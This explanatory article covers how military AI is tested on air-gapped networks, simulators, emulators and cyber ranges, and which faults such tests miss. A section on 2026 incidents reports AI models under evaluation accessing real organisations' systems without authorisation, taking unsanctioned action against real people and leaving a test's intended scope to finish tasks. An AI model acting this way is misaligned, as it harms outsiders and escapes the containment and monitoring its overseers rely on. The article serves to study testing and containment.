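# Testing military AI on isolated networks and emulated hardware, and the faults such tests miss

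## The stages of testing, from simulation to the field

Military AI systems, such as software that picks out vehicles in drone video, are tested in stages before armed forces rely on them. Much of the testing takes place on computers with no connection to outside networks, while other software imitates the networks, sensors and processors the system will use in service. Isolation keeps a faulty program away from anything it could damage, and imitation lets testers repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without losing an aircraft. But every imitation differs in some way from what it replaces, and faults that depend on that difference will not appear until a later test or until the system is in use.

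Armed forces have traditionally divided testing into developmental and operational. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and check the system against its specifications throughout design. In operational testing, typical users try the finished system under conditions as close as possible to combat, so evaluators can judge whether it is fit for use. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, an aircraft that failed its operational test went back to developmental testing. The study's committee concluded that such a sharp separation does not work for AI, because a learned model needs retesting as its surroundings change.

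*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), written at Fujitsu's European research arm, divides testing more finely, into six stages: an offline benchmark, pure simulation, software-in-the-loop testing, hardware-in-the-loop testing, a supervised field trial and continuous monitoring in service. It covers robots, vehicles and industrial plants in general, not weapons. At each stage testers give up one simplifying assumption and accept a new risk. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out a similar sequence for military machines, with some different names for the stages.

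### A drone on the ladder

In a hypothetical small reconnaissance drone, a camera feeds a neural network, a program that has learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The network draws a box around each vehicle it recognises. An autopilot on a second circuit board steers to keep a chosen vehicle in view, and a radio sends the picture to an operator. The target platform consists of the drone's processors, sensors, operating system and drivers (the small programs through which software controls a device). The deployed build is the exact compiled software and model file that technicians load onto that platform. A program called a compiler translates the engineers' source code into instructions for one type of processor, so the same source code can yield many different builds, and the drone runs only one of them.

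The cheapest test of the drone is done on a workstation, without flying anything. Testers run the recogniser over several thousand photographs in which people have marked every vehicle, and count the misses and false alarms. The photographs and the trained network are real, but the test leaves out flight, timing and the rest of the software. It reveals plain misrecognition, such as taking a tractor for a troop carrier or missing white trucks on snow. The Department of Defense recommends starting at about this scale, and gives the example of a target detector together with the camera that feeds it. A whole autonomous machine can encounter too many situations to test them all. But as Singh and colleagues point out, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule) does not test feedback. In flight, the network's answer to one image affects the next, because the autopilot turns the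 camera towards whatever the network has just reported. With a fixed set of photographs, it has no such effect.

To close that loop, testers use a simulator, which is software that models the behaviour of a world, a vehicle or a network without running the real device's code. Equations and computer graphics represent the roads, the weather, the trucks and the drone's flight, and the drone's decision software may also be a simplified model. Testers can now see faults that develop over time. For example, the drone might lose a truck behind a barn, pick up a different one on the far side, and follow it for the rest of the mission. Simulations can also run faster than real time, and the Department of Defense describes examining performance over trillions of scenarios in this way. It warns that some decision software runs properly only at normal speed, and that speeding up the simulated world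 around it makes the result less realistic.

Simulation adds the risk of errors in the simulator's own model. For example, a real camera's images blur when the drone banks sharply. If the simulator renders every frame crisp, no number of simulated flights will reveal that the recogniser fails on blurred ones. Engineers call such mismatches the reality gap. Fidelity is how closely a stand-in matches the real thing in the respects that matter to a given test, so crisp frames may do no harm in a test of route planning but ruin a test of recognition.

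In a software-in-the-loop test, the system's real software runs against the simulated world, still on ordinary computers. The drone's recogniser, autopilot and radio software now exchange real messages, which exposes integration faults. For example, the recogniser might report a truck's position in pixels from the corner of the image, while the autopilot expects degrees from the centre. ArduPilot's *SITL Simulator (Software in the Loop)* describes this setup for a widely used open-source autopilot. An ordinary C++ compiler turns the autopilot code into a program for a PC, and a flight model supplies the sensor readings. Developers benefit greatly from being able to use desktop debuggers and analysis tools, but they are not testing the deployed build. The source code is largely the same, but it has been compiled for a different processor and runs with the timing of a desktop machine.

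An emulator can narrow the difference. The glossary of NAFEMS, an engineering-simulation association, defines emulation as modelling that accepts the same inputs as the original system and produces the same outputs. For testing purposes, an emulator is software or equipment that imitates a particular device closely enough for that device's own software to run on it or communicate with it. An emulator of the drone's onboard computer would let a laptop run the deployed build itself, instruction by instruction. Another might connect to the autopilot by cable and respond exactly as a satellite-navigation receiver would. A simulator of the drone only has to reproduce how a drone moves, so it needs neither the build nor the cable.

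A hardware-in-the-loop test uses the real processor or device, while a computer still simulates its surroundings. For the drone, both circuit boards lie on a bench and receive simulated images and motion. Testers can now measure how long the real boards take, how much memory they use and what happens when they get hot. Suppose the recogniser needs 50 milliseconds per frame on a workstation and 250 on the drone. A truck moving at 15 metres per second travels less than a metre in 50 milliseconds but nearly four metres in 250. The drone's autopilot therefore steers towards a place the truck has already left, even though every box the network draws is correct. The Department of Defense also has a narrower test, processor-in-the-loop testing, which runs the decision software on the target computing hardware to check whether its decisions arrive in time.

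A later stage of testing does not always include everything in the stage before it. The documentation of PX4, another open-source autopilot, gives an example, though it concerns drone software in general and no military AI system. PX4's *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)* describes a mode that runs the normal firmware (the software stored on the board) on a real flight controller but starts none of the real sensors. Simulated data enters at a different point than in the software-in-the-loop mode, and core modules bypass some of their normal functions, so the page concludes that the software-in-the-loop mode executes more of the standard code. PX4's companion page, *Hardware Simulation*, states the opposite, that simulation on the flight controller exercises more of the flight code and sometimes exposes problems that a desktop computer, or even a different controller board, would hide.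 The first account is more specific, since it names the modules that skip work, but the two can both be right about the faults they address. Some standard PX4 firmware also lacks a module that the hardware mode requires, so users must rebuild the firmware to include it, and the software they test then differs slightly from the software that was going to fly.

A supervised field trial puts the whole drone in the air, with its real camera, over real ground. Glare, dust, vibration and a loose connector can cause failures that nobody thought to write into a simulator, and people nearby can get hurt. The situation is still artificial. In the live developmental test that the Department of Defense describes, the trial takes place on a closed course, and the test team plans and controls what the machine encounters. Some trials expose a live aircraft to simulated targets or threats. An operational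 test goes further by placing the drone in a realistic wargame or training exercise, where ordinary soldiers operate it alongside other equipment. Singh and colleagues consider records of incidents and human interventions the main product of a field trial.

Once the drone is in service, nothing is simulated, and faults caused by changing conditions first become visible. When an opponent adopts new camouflage, or the unit moves from farmland to desert, the recogniser's error rate rises even though its code is unchanged. The National Academies consider it certain that deployed models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. Monitoring detects the change only if the drone records its sensor data and somebody gets the recordings back to the people who can retrain the model. Commercial tools for this work are commonly designed for a constant,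 fast connection, which the National Academies committee expects to be unavailable in most Air Force operations. The Department of Defense also describes an onboard monitor that can block an unsafe action during a mission, and post-mission checks that conditions are still within the limits for which the model is valid.

### Two meanings of air-gapping

The system needs more containment at later stages of testing. In a photograph test, the recogniser has nothing to act on. From the software-in-the-loop stage onwards, the system has real interfaces, and Singh and colleagues warn that a stored password or a bridge between programs can let it reach real services even while its surroundings are simulated. At the hardware stage, the same message that moved a simulated propeller can move a real one, so testers also need emergency stops that work independently of the software. Singh and colleagues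 point out that a stop command is not independent if it waits in the same blocked message queue as everything else.

One remedy is an air gap, which means that a computer system has no connection to outside networks. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), defines it as an interface at which two systems have no physical connection and any logical connection is not automated, so in practice a person has to carry data across.

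A cyber range is a closed network that imitates a real one, used for tests and for exercises in attack and defence. On a range, the drone's ground station might sit among copies of a headquarters' servers while testers try to break in and send the autopilot false commands. They can carry out attacks that would be reckless on a live network, and the range records them in detail. But testers cannot tell from a log of forged commands whether the drone would have crashed. Singh and colleagues think a range cannot establish physical safety unless the experiment connects the break-in to its physical effect.

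In all these cases the air gap lasts only as long as the test. Other systems are permanently air-gapped in everyday use. Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract that November to supply NATO's communications agency with an air-gapped, AI-capable cloud for the alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre. Breaking Defense (2025) explained that all software and data in such an installation sit on a government intranet with no cable, wireless or other link to the global internet.

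How much an isolated test can show therefore depends on where the system will be used. If the drone passes its tests on a sealed laboratory network and its ground station then joins a unit's working command network, it is exposed for the first time to everything the laboratory kept out. An analysis program for the NATO centre will have no internet connection in service either, so in that one respect a sealed laboratory resembles the place where it will run. Its difficulty comes after deployment, when updates and error records have to cross the air gap.

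Secrecy is separate from both kinds of isolation. Classification restricts who may see the information on a network, and a classified network may or may not be air-gapped, meaning cut off from other networks. The US War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announces that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, will deploy AI on the department's classified networks, but it does not state that those networks are air-gapped.

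### From one stage to the next

Every stage is needed because methods that cover huge numbers of situations simplify them, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to alternate between the two. Large batches of simulated runs show where the drone succeeds and fails. Testers then set aside the conditions whose outcome they already know and use their few realistic flights on the rest. When a flight contradicts the simulated results, the cause is usually a flaw in the simulation, which testers fix before running the batch again.

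Using simulation results to choose test flights is a sensible way to limit their number, but an error in the simulator can then rule out the flights that would expose it. If the simulated fog is too thin, the recogniser will cope with it easily, the planners will leave fog out of the flight tests, and no flight will reveal the error. Some realistic tests therefore need to cover conditions that look safe in simulation.

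The most realistic test, a field trial, can also miss faults that earlier tests could have caught. Singh and colleagues give the example of a software race, a fault that occurs only when two operations finish in an unlucky order. If the drone's logs do not record that order, testers may see the crash in a field trial but be unable to find its cause. A simulation that testers can repeat exactly is better for finding the cause, but it cannot establish how fast a physical relay responds.

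Suppose the drone keeps its truck in view in 9,900 of 10,000 simulated runs. That result describes only those runs. The claim that the drone will do the same over a real town also depends on assumptions about the camera, the timing, the choice of scenarios and much else, and Singh and colleagues would treat the claim as no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Whoever approves the drone's move from computer to bench, from bench to range, or from range to a unit in the field has to decide what a clean result at one stage shows about the next.

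## How a system is cut off from networks for testing, and what the cut removes

To prepare an isolated test, technicians remove every outside connection, then use other routes to bring in whatever the system needs to run. The second step usually takes longer and causes many of the differences between an isolated test and real use.

### Building an isolated network

Technicians start by unplugging network cables and removing or disabling Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile-phone circuits. These steps don't fully isolate the reconnaissance drone, which needs a radio to fly and also has a satellite-navigation receiver. Testers either run the radio signal to the ground station through a cable or put the drone and station in a shielded room, whose metal walls block radio waves. The navigation receiver then gets no signal, so testers have to generate an artificial one.

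Many test environments use software to separate the system from outside networks. A firewall blocks unwanted traffic, or the system runs inside a virtual machine, a software-defined computer within a real one. This is cheaper than a separate room of equipment and quicker to reset, but one wrong setting can break the separation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses this kind of isolation, which the company uses when testing its Claude language models for hacking ability. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and it now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every such evaluation. By default, the environment may connect only to the model, which runs elsewhere, and the access keys for that connection stay outside the environment.

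Some isolated networks still need fresh data, which a one-way link, often called a data diode, can supply. In a common design, a light source on the outer network shines down an optical fibre to a detector on the inner one. No fibre runs back, so software on the inner network cannot send secrets out through that hardware. Many network protocols fail over such a link because they require the receiver to acknowledge each message. The sending computer gets no confirmation that data arrived, so it adds spare copies or error-correcting codes. A network with a one-way link has no air gap under CISA's definition because the transfer is automatic.

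Somebody has to carry data across a true air gap. A technician copies the files onto a disk and scans them for malware at a checking station, a separate machine that belongs to neither network. The technician also computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compares it with the code the publisher announced. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, though the publisher's original could still be flawed.

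Modern software uses packages, ready-made pieces of code that an installer normally fetches from public servers, and each package may need several others. The team has to copy all of them to a server inside the isolated network, along with the model file, the maps and the test data. A missing package is easy to find because the installation stops with an error, but an outdated one may install normally and behave slightly differently from the version the developers used.

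Logs stay inside as well, because an error report might quote a secret document or reveal where a camera was pointing. A reviewer has to clear each report before it leaves, and the engineers who wrote the software may get only a summary. Small omissions can matter, as in Singh and colleagues' example of a robot test that has a complete record of contact forces but no calibration file for the sensor, and so may not support any claim about safe contact.

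Armed forces accept all this work partly to protect secrets. A realistic test of the drone might use real intelligence photographs, which must not leak. Isolation also contains attacks. Testers who plant real malware on the ground station need to know that it cannot spread. AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own sequences of actions, need containment even when nobody is attacking them, because an agent may act on a computer that the testers never meant to include. Finally, isolation makes a test repeatable. If the recogniser fails, then passes after a repair with the same packages, maps and messages, the engineers can be fairly confident that the repair made the difference. On a connected network, somebody else might have changed a map server between the two tests.

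According to Singh and colleagues, sandboxing and virtual machines can show that a system is contained, but any other claim about the system needs further evidence.

### What goes missing with the connection

Anything the outside network supplied either stops working or needs a local replacement. These replacements tend to be more reliable than the originals, so they hide faults.

For example, an isolated computer loses the time server that normally corrects its clock. An ordinary quartz clock may gain or lose 20 millionths of a second every second, or about 1.7 seconds a day, so two isolated machines that drift in opposite directions could disagree by more than a minute and a half after a month. Testers notice that their logs no longer line up, so they install a local time server and all the clocks agree. In service, however, the drone might take its time from navigation satellites while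 the ground station uses a headquarters clock. If the two clocks are two seconds apart, the station will misplace a truck moving at 15 metres per second by 30 metres. Testers cannot find this error in a laboratory where every machine uses the same time server. Another fault appears only when a connection returns and a clock that has drifted for weeks jumps to the correct time. Software that measures a delay by subtracting one clock reading from another can then produce a negative delay.

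Programs check the identity of other machines with certificates, which are signed files stating that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular name between two dates. A program verifies the signature and the dates, and it may also contact the issuer to check whether the certificate has been revoked. On an isolated network, it cannot reach the issuer. Some programs then refuse to connect, and others connect anyway. A hurried test team may switch the checks off. If that setting remains in the deployed build, the drone's ground station will accept maps or commands from an impostor. The test will not reveal this problem because the isolated network contains no impostors. A two-week test is also too short to show what happens when a one-year certificate expires.

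Isolation cuts off remote services such as login systems, licence checks, map servers and language models that run in a provider's data centre. Testers typically replace each one with a small program that returns a correct answer at once. The real service might take ten seconds, refuse requests above a daily limit, or give different answers after its provider installs a new model, and the test doesn't show how the software would respond.

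Isolation also stops software updates, which helps make the test repeatable. But the frozen software keeps its known security holes, and the update process goes untested. Once the system enters service and receives several months of updates together, it no longer runs the build that passed. If a radio link drops during an update, the system can also be left with a new model file that its old software cannot read.

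An isolated network usually carries little traffic, so a test with three users won't reveal how sharply delays grow under heavy load. For example, a server that takes exactly two seconds to answer each question and handles one at a time can answer at most 30 a minute. A lone tester always waits two seconds. If 27 questions a minute arrive at random moments, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 11 seconds, and at 29 a minute the average rises to 31 seconds.

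### A hidden dependency in each direction

Software can depend on a connection without anyone on the team knowing. For example, a drone's operator orders it to fly 120 metres above the ground, but the autopilot works in height above sea level, so the ground station has to add the elevation of the terrain. It uses a mapping library that downloads an elevation table from the vendor's server the first time it needs one, then keeps a copy. Every developer's computer downloaded its copy months ago, so nobody thinks to list the table among the files for the isolated network.

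The download fails on that network, and the library's error-handling code returns an elevation of zero. If the simulated mission is set on a plateau 300 metres high, the station sends the drone to a point 180 metres underground. The drone hits a hillside in the first run, and the team finds the cause within a day. But if the mission is set near a coast, where the ground is 5 metres above sea level, the drone flies 115 metres above the ground instead of 120 and the test passes. The fault then goes unnoticed until a unit takes the drone into the hills, again on an isolated network. Developers could have found it earlier by starting the software on a newly installed machine with no connection and recording every download it attempted.

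In the reverse case, software works only because the test is isolated. The ground station also receives the positions of friendly vehicles, so the operator can tell them from the enemy's. In the laboratory, a recorded file supplies these positions, with one complete message per vehicle every second. The programmer has mistakenly stamped each position with the time it arrived instead of the time the vehicle measured it. Over a short cable, the two times differ by a few thousandths of a second.

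In the field, a message might wait 40 seconds in a congested radio network, during which a truck moving at 15 metres per second travels 600 metres. The station then shows the truck at its old position, marked as current, while the box that the recogniser draws around the actual truck has no friendly label. If a malformed message arrives without a longitude, the software may convert the blank to zero and move the vehicle to the Greenwich meridian, off the operator's map. Or the routine that reads the feed may crash, leaving the last positions on a frozen map that looks live.

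Replaying a steady recording also doesn't test what happens when a lost connection returns. After a ten-minute outage with 200 vehicles reporting every second, 120,000 stored messages may arrive together. If the station can process 1,000 messages a second, it needs two and a half minutes to clear the backlog, because 200 new ones keep arriving each second. If it handles messages in order, it displays old positions until the backlog is cleared.

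Neither fault involves the neural network. The recogniser may find every truck correctly in both cases, and its score on the photographs would be the same online and offline.

### Language models on classified networks

Large language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because companies generally build and test them on connected commercial clouds. The War Department's May 2026 agreements with eight companies cover two categories of classified network. Impact Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Impact Level 7 holds more tightly restricted data. Breaking Defense noted that "Impact Level 7" is only a semi-official term. Some of the companies were still settling contract details when the department announced the agreements.

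The War Department's release does not mention testing, either before or after the move. It says that the companies will provide resources for deployment on both types of network, for "lawful operational use". It also reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used the department's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there. Those figures do not measure how often the answers were right. A press release may omit what a contract requires, so the models may still be tested after they move.

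There is good reason to retest a commercial language model after moving it to an isolated network, because copying the model file does not copy the services around it. For example, a connected model can look up whether a port is open today. Without a web connection or a local substitute, the same model has only its training data, which may be many months old, and it may answer just as fluently. Anthropic's generally released models also come with classifiers, separate programs that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited uses. If a provider runs such checks on its own servers, they will be absent from a classified network until somebody installs them there. A safety result from the commercial cloud covers the model and its checks together, so it does not apply to the model alone.

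Isolation also limits how much the model's makers can help. On a commercial cloud, their engineers can study failures and release a correction within days, but on a classified network they need security clearance to see the failure, and the corrected model has to go through the transfer process again.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate models has not kept up. They write that the number of AI suppliers authorised for the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation infrastructure, workforce or legal capacity. A January 2026 strategy required the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of release, and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. A presidential memorandum in June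 made assurance one of its four pillars but assigned it no office or money. Kane and Chaudhry are critics of the policy, but the deadline is hard to reconcile with isolation, because each new model must be transferred and installed within those 30 days before testing on the final network can start.

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relayed a March 2026 report by MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official. Until then, the language models could read classified documents but did not learn from them. Under the plan, companies would train copies of their models on secret data in accredited data centres, and company staff would see that data only in rare cases and with clearance. The Pentagon intended to try the models first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. That would be a sensible rehearsal of the training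 process, but it cannot show how well a model learns from secret sensors whose pictures look different. A model trained on secret reports might also repeat them, so it would presumably have to stay on classified systems, out of reach of the provider's usual test equipment.

### Realism and containment in the 2026 incidents

An isolated test becomes unsafe if its isolation fails, and several disclosures in 2026 showed that this can happen. All concerned tests of commercial models, and none involved a military system. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had acted on the real systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.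 The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the network was open to the internet, which neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew. For most of each run, the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

Nobody was watching closely enough to notice at the time, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that came to light only in August because the first search had missed some of the records. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. Logs kept inside a test environment do little for containment if people read them months later.

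In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's conduct and what its makers intend). By the end of August, it blamed both kinds of failure. A properly closed network would have prevented the harm, but it also would not have shown how the models behave when they find signs that a target is real. One model stopped once it had such evidence, while an older one continued. Anthropic was cautious about reading this as a sign of improvement because there were so few cases and no controlled comparison.

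Some testers deliberately leave the connection open. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to measure what they can do, including how useful they might be to an attacker. The institute had a legitimate reason for the connection, since a model may be able to do things with live websites that it could not attempt on an isolated network. But AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation of this type in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations who had not agreed to take part.

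In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company said the effects were minimal. It suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reported that the suspension would last until the company could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. Anthropic also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. Suspending access protects outsiders but removes the conditions in which these cases came to light. A copied website would have shown the same behaviour only if its builders had copied the restrictions that the models worked around.

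Isolation can also change an agent's behaviour. Anthropic found that when a task needs something the closed network lacks, agents often look for another way to finish it and may leave the intended scope of the test. The company therefore asks its partners to confirm beforehand that every task can be solved. It also wants prompts to tell the model not to access the internet, not merely state that there is no internet access. The instruction still applies if a misconfigured network makes that statement false.

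Anthropic's August rules make isolation the default for cybersecurity tests and treat a live connection as an exception. For unreleased models, the company and the outside tester first have to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its declared limits. A real-time monitor may make a connected test acceptable when the worst outcome is an unwanted visit to a website. It is less adequate when one message could launch an aircraft, because halting the run afterwards would not recall the aircraft.

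Testers of military systems can restore some of the missing realism without a two-way connection. A one-way link can bring the live feed of vehicle positions into the drone's test network, including late and damaged messages, while preventing the ground station from sending anything back through it. Recorded traffic can do much the same if the recording keeps the gaps and errors. Neither method works for a map server or a remote language model, which must receive a request before it can respond. If the test must stay closed, the testers have to build an imitation of that service inside the test network.

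## How simulated networks differ from real ones

Testers usually build a simulated network by dividing a few large servers into virtual machines. Each virtual machine runs a real operating system and real programs, so a mail server on the test network can have the same security holes as one at a headquarters. Software switches join the machines into subnets, and a virtual firewall controls the traffic between subnets. Once the layout works, testers save a snapshot, which is a stored copy of every machine's state. They restore it before each run, so even an attack that wrecks the whole network does no lasting damage.

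Any attack would stand out on a network with no other activity, so testers add scripted users. For *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) built a network of 37 machines on Crate, a cyber range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency maintains. Scripted users exchanged emails, opened files and visited internal websites on a schedule, and a simulated administrator occasionally logged in to other machines. An automated attack tool called Lore tried to take over one machine after another. It logged its successes and failures so the researchers could later check what had happened.

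Messages between virtual machines on one server arrive in well under a millisecond and almost never get lost. To imitate a longer or poorer link, testers insert a program that delays each packet (a small unit of data) by a set time, discards a set percentage of packets and caps the bits sent per second. A common choice is netem, which comes with Linux. For a satellite link, testers might set a delay of 300 milliseconds, a loss of 1% and a bandwidth of 2 megabits per second.

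### Imitating a radio link

Fixed settings model a cable better than a radio link. The reconnaissance drone's link changes whenever the drone turns, climbs or passes behind a hill, so a radio emulator has to keep recalculating the link from the positions of both ends.

*ACHEM* (Gürses and Sichitiu, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail in wireless emulation. At the packet level, an emulator handles whole packets and decides whether and when each one arrives. At the sample level, it handles the stream of numbers from which a radio builds its signal. If two drones transmit on the same frequency at once, the emulator adds their streams together, and the receiving software has to process the garbled sum. At the radio-frequency level, testers use real radios but replace the antennas with cables, and a device between them weakens and distorts the signal. This method is the most realistic,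 but it costs a lot to build and soon falls behind new radio hardware.

EMANE, the Extendable Mobile Ad-hoc Network Emulator, came mainly from the US Naval Research Laboratory, and researchers have often used it to imitate tactical radio networks. *Dynamic Routing for Flying Ad Hoc Networks* (2014) describes its use with a group of drones. Each drone's real routing software runs in its own Linux container, a lighter alternative to a virtual machine. EMANE reads the drones' positions from flight logs and calculates how much the signal weakens between each pair. It also imitates the rules the radios follow to share a channel. The researchers added errors to the positions sent to the routing software, because real satellite-navigation receivers make errors too.

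EMANE reproduces only the lowest layers of a network, so real software or another emulator must supply everything above them. *Menes* (2020) lists EMANE's radio models, which include Wi-Fi, LTE mobile networks and a scheme in which radios transmit in fixed time slots. A military radio that works differently needs its own model, and an error in that model will affect every test that uses it. *Software-Defined Multi-domain Tactical Networks* (2020), a survey, judged that EMANE lacked an accurate model of interference. A later survey, *Digital Twin-Enabled Domain Adaptation for Zero-Touch UAV Networks* (2023), includes interference among the effects EMANE generates but doesn't measure how accurately EMANE reproduces it.

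### Military ranges and the case for them

The National Cyber Range Complex is the main US range for testing military systems against cyberattack. According to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex*, the complex joins several sites through a network that keeps work at different security levels apart. The original single range could run four tests at different classification levels at once. NAVAIR's *National Cyber Range Complex Patuxent River* describes a site that emulates Defense Department networks, including degraded links, background traffic and the system that issues and checks certificates. A sealed laboratory that switches off certificate checks could therefore test those checks at Patuxent River. The site also has real radio devices and hardware-in-the-loop components.

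The Persistent Cyber Training Environment is mainly for training people. Participants reach it through a web portal, so it has no air gap. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (Cashman, Milner and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week National Guard exercise on it, with about 1,500 virtual machines and more than 300 participants. Most of the machines were Windows workstations on which scripted users generated ordinary traffic. The platform can also connect to a derelict town with working utilities, where a network attack can have physical effects.

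The researchers used the exercise to test a prototype AI tool that condenses records of network traffic for analysis. The service that copied traffic to the tool sometimes failed, leaving the tool with no data. A test on a saved file of traffic would not have revealed the tool's dependence on that service. But the exercise network produced only about 20 megabytes of recorded traffic an hour. The tool coped with half the processor cores and an eighth of the memory that its makers recommend for a full enterprise network, but this is little evidence of how it would perform on one.

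Armed forces pay for such networks partly because they cannot lawfully or safely hold some tests anywhere else. A jammer on a live frequency could cut off an ambulance service or an aircraft, and US law forbids private operators to use one. On an emulator, testers can jam a drone's link a thousand times, change one line of the drone's software and repeat exactly the same jamming. *OpenAirLink* (2024) points out that experimenters cannot control many of the influences on a radio link in the open air. An agent that learns to attack networks by trial and error also makes mistakes early in its training, and *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) considers it unsafe to train one directly on an organisation's working systems.

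*ESWORD* (2023) compared real jamming with its imitation on Colosseum, a large radio-frequency emulator. On the real network, the data rate fell by almost 60% once the jammer came on. On the emulator it fell more slowly, by 40% within the first second. The researchers thought this might be because the distances between the radios differed. The slower fall may not matter when testing whether a drone can work under steady jamming, but it would matter when testing how quickly the drone notices the jamming and changes channel.

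### A correct average that hides a fault

An emulator can match a real link's measured loss rate exactly, and tests on it can still miss a fault. Suppose a control station sends an unmanned truck a heartbeat, a short message confirming that the link works, every second. If the truck misses five in a row, it enters a safe mode and stops. Engineers measure the real link, find that it loses 2% of messages, and set the emulator to discard 2% at random.

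If the losses are independent, the probability that five given heartbeats in a row all fail is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0000000032,

or about 3 in a billion. A one-hour test contains roughly 3,600 places where such a run could begin, so the chance of seeing even one is about 1 in 90,000. If the engineers left the emulator running, they would wait about ten years on average for the first stop.

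The real link loses messages in bursts, not independently. It works perfectly for 490 seconds, then fails for 10 seconds while the truck passes behind a ridge. Ten seconds in every 500 is also 2%, but each outage removes about ten heartbeats in a row, so the truck stops every time, roughly seven times an hour. The engineers measured the average correctly, and a longer measurement would give the same figure.

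A more suitable emulator would switch between a working state and a blocked one. Each second, a working link has a 1 in 490 chance of becoming blocked, and a blocked link has a 1 in 10 chance of recovering. The average loss is still 2% and the average outage still lasts 10 seconds, but the lengths vary. About 66% of outages (0.9⁴) cover at least five heartbeats and so stop the truck. That figure understates the problem, but an hour's test would almost certainly reveal it. To choose these settings, the engineers need records of when the losses occurred as well as how many there were.

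*ERRANT* (2021), a study of ordinary mobile-phone networks, compared an emulator that draws new settings for every run from real measurements with a simple netem script that varies the delay but always uses the average bandwidth. Relying on the average made the script's results unrealistic for both web browsing and video streaming.

Testers who replay a recording of a real link don't have to choose the emulator's settings, but the recording can also be wrong. *The Challenges of Trace-Driven Wi-Fi Emulation* (2020) found heavy packet loss in its recordings and traced it to the recording tool. The tool's designers had tuned it for mobile-phone networks, so it sent data faster than the Wi-Fi driver could accept, and the driver dropped the excess. Software tested with those recordings would have faced losses that the Wi-Fi link never caused.

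### The same drone software in emulated and real air

The clearest measurements of how emulated radio differs from real radio come from AERPAW, a civilian US research platform for drones and wireless communication. It has an outdoor test site in North Carolina and an emulated copy of that site. Researchers develop software in the copy, and AERPAW's staff then move the same software containers to real drones.

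In a 2023 student competition, a drone had ten minutes to locate a hidden vehicle from the strength of its radio signal. Each finalist's software made three searches in the emulated copy and three in the field. Kudyba, Mandapaka and colleagues (2024), in *A UAV-assisted Wireless Localization Challenge on AERPAW*, report the average errors of the top three teams:

| Team | Error in the emulated copy | Error in the field |
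|---|---|---|
| New York University | 2.6 m | 68.3 m |
| University of North Texas | 27.7 m | 47.8 m |
| University of Georgia | 29.6 m | 66.6 m |

The team that was far ahead in the emulated copy finished last of the three in the field. The emulated radio signal weakened smoothly with distance, apart from 10 decibels of added noise. In the field, the signal often dropped by 30 to 40 decibels, to between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its power. The New York team had tuned its method through extensive experiments in the emulated copy. The North Texas team noticed that the emulated signals looked too clean, so it averaged eight readings at a time, and it won in the field. The Georgia team found in its own laboratory that the receiver sometimes lost the signal abruptly, so it added a filter for bad readings. It could not find the right setting in advance because, as *Bayesian Optimization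 for Fast Radio Mapping and Localization* (2024) explains, the emulated noise did not match the real noise. On the third field search, its error was 130 metres.

Three searches per team on a single day are too few to rank the methods reliably, but the change from 2.6 metres to 68.3 is too large to attribute to chance. The same emulated copy reproduced the drones' flight accurately because the virtual drones ran the same autopilot software as the real ones and the task kept them well within their limits. The radio part was much less accurate because AERPAW's staff had built it mainly so that researchers could get their software working before a flight. It served that purpose, and according to Masrur, Özdemir and colleagues (2025), in *Collection*, the emulated runs also helped the site's operators remove bugs before the field runs.

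Field data can narrow the gap between simulated and real networks. *Digital Twins and Testbeds for Supporting AI Research with Autonomous Vehicle Networks* (Gürses, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) reports that a neural network trained on simulated signals to locate a vehicle had very high errors in the field overall, and the highest where the vehicle was outside the drone's permitted flight area. The researchers then adjusted the simulator with flight logs from the AERPAW competition, retrained the network, and got smaller errors. They tested it on logs from the same competition, so the improvement may not carry over to another landscape. *Collection* (Hossen, Dickerson and colleagues, 2026) describes AERPAW's next competition, in which the emulated signal included a reflection from the ground but still left out fading (rapid changes in signal strength) and hardware imperfections. The organisers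 gave the field results 80% of the weight in the final ranking.

### Defence agents and ordinary users

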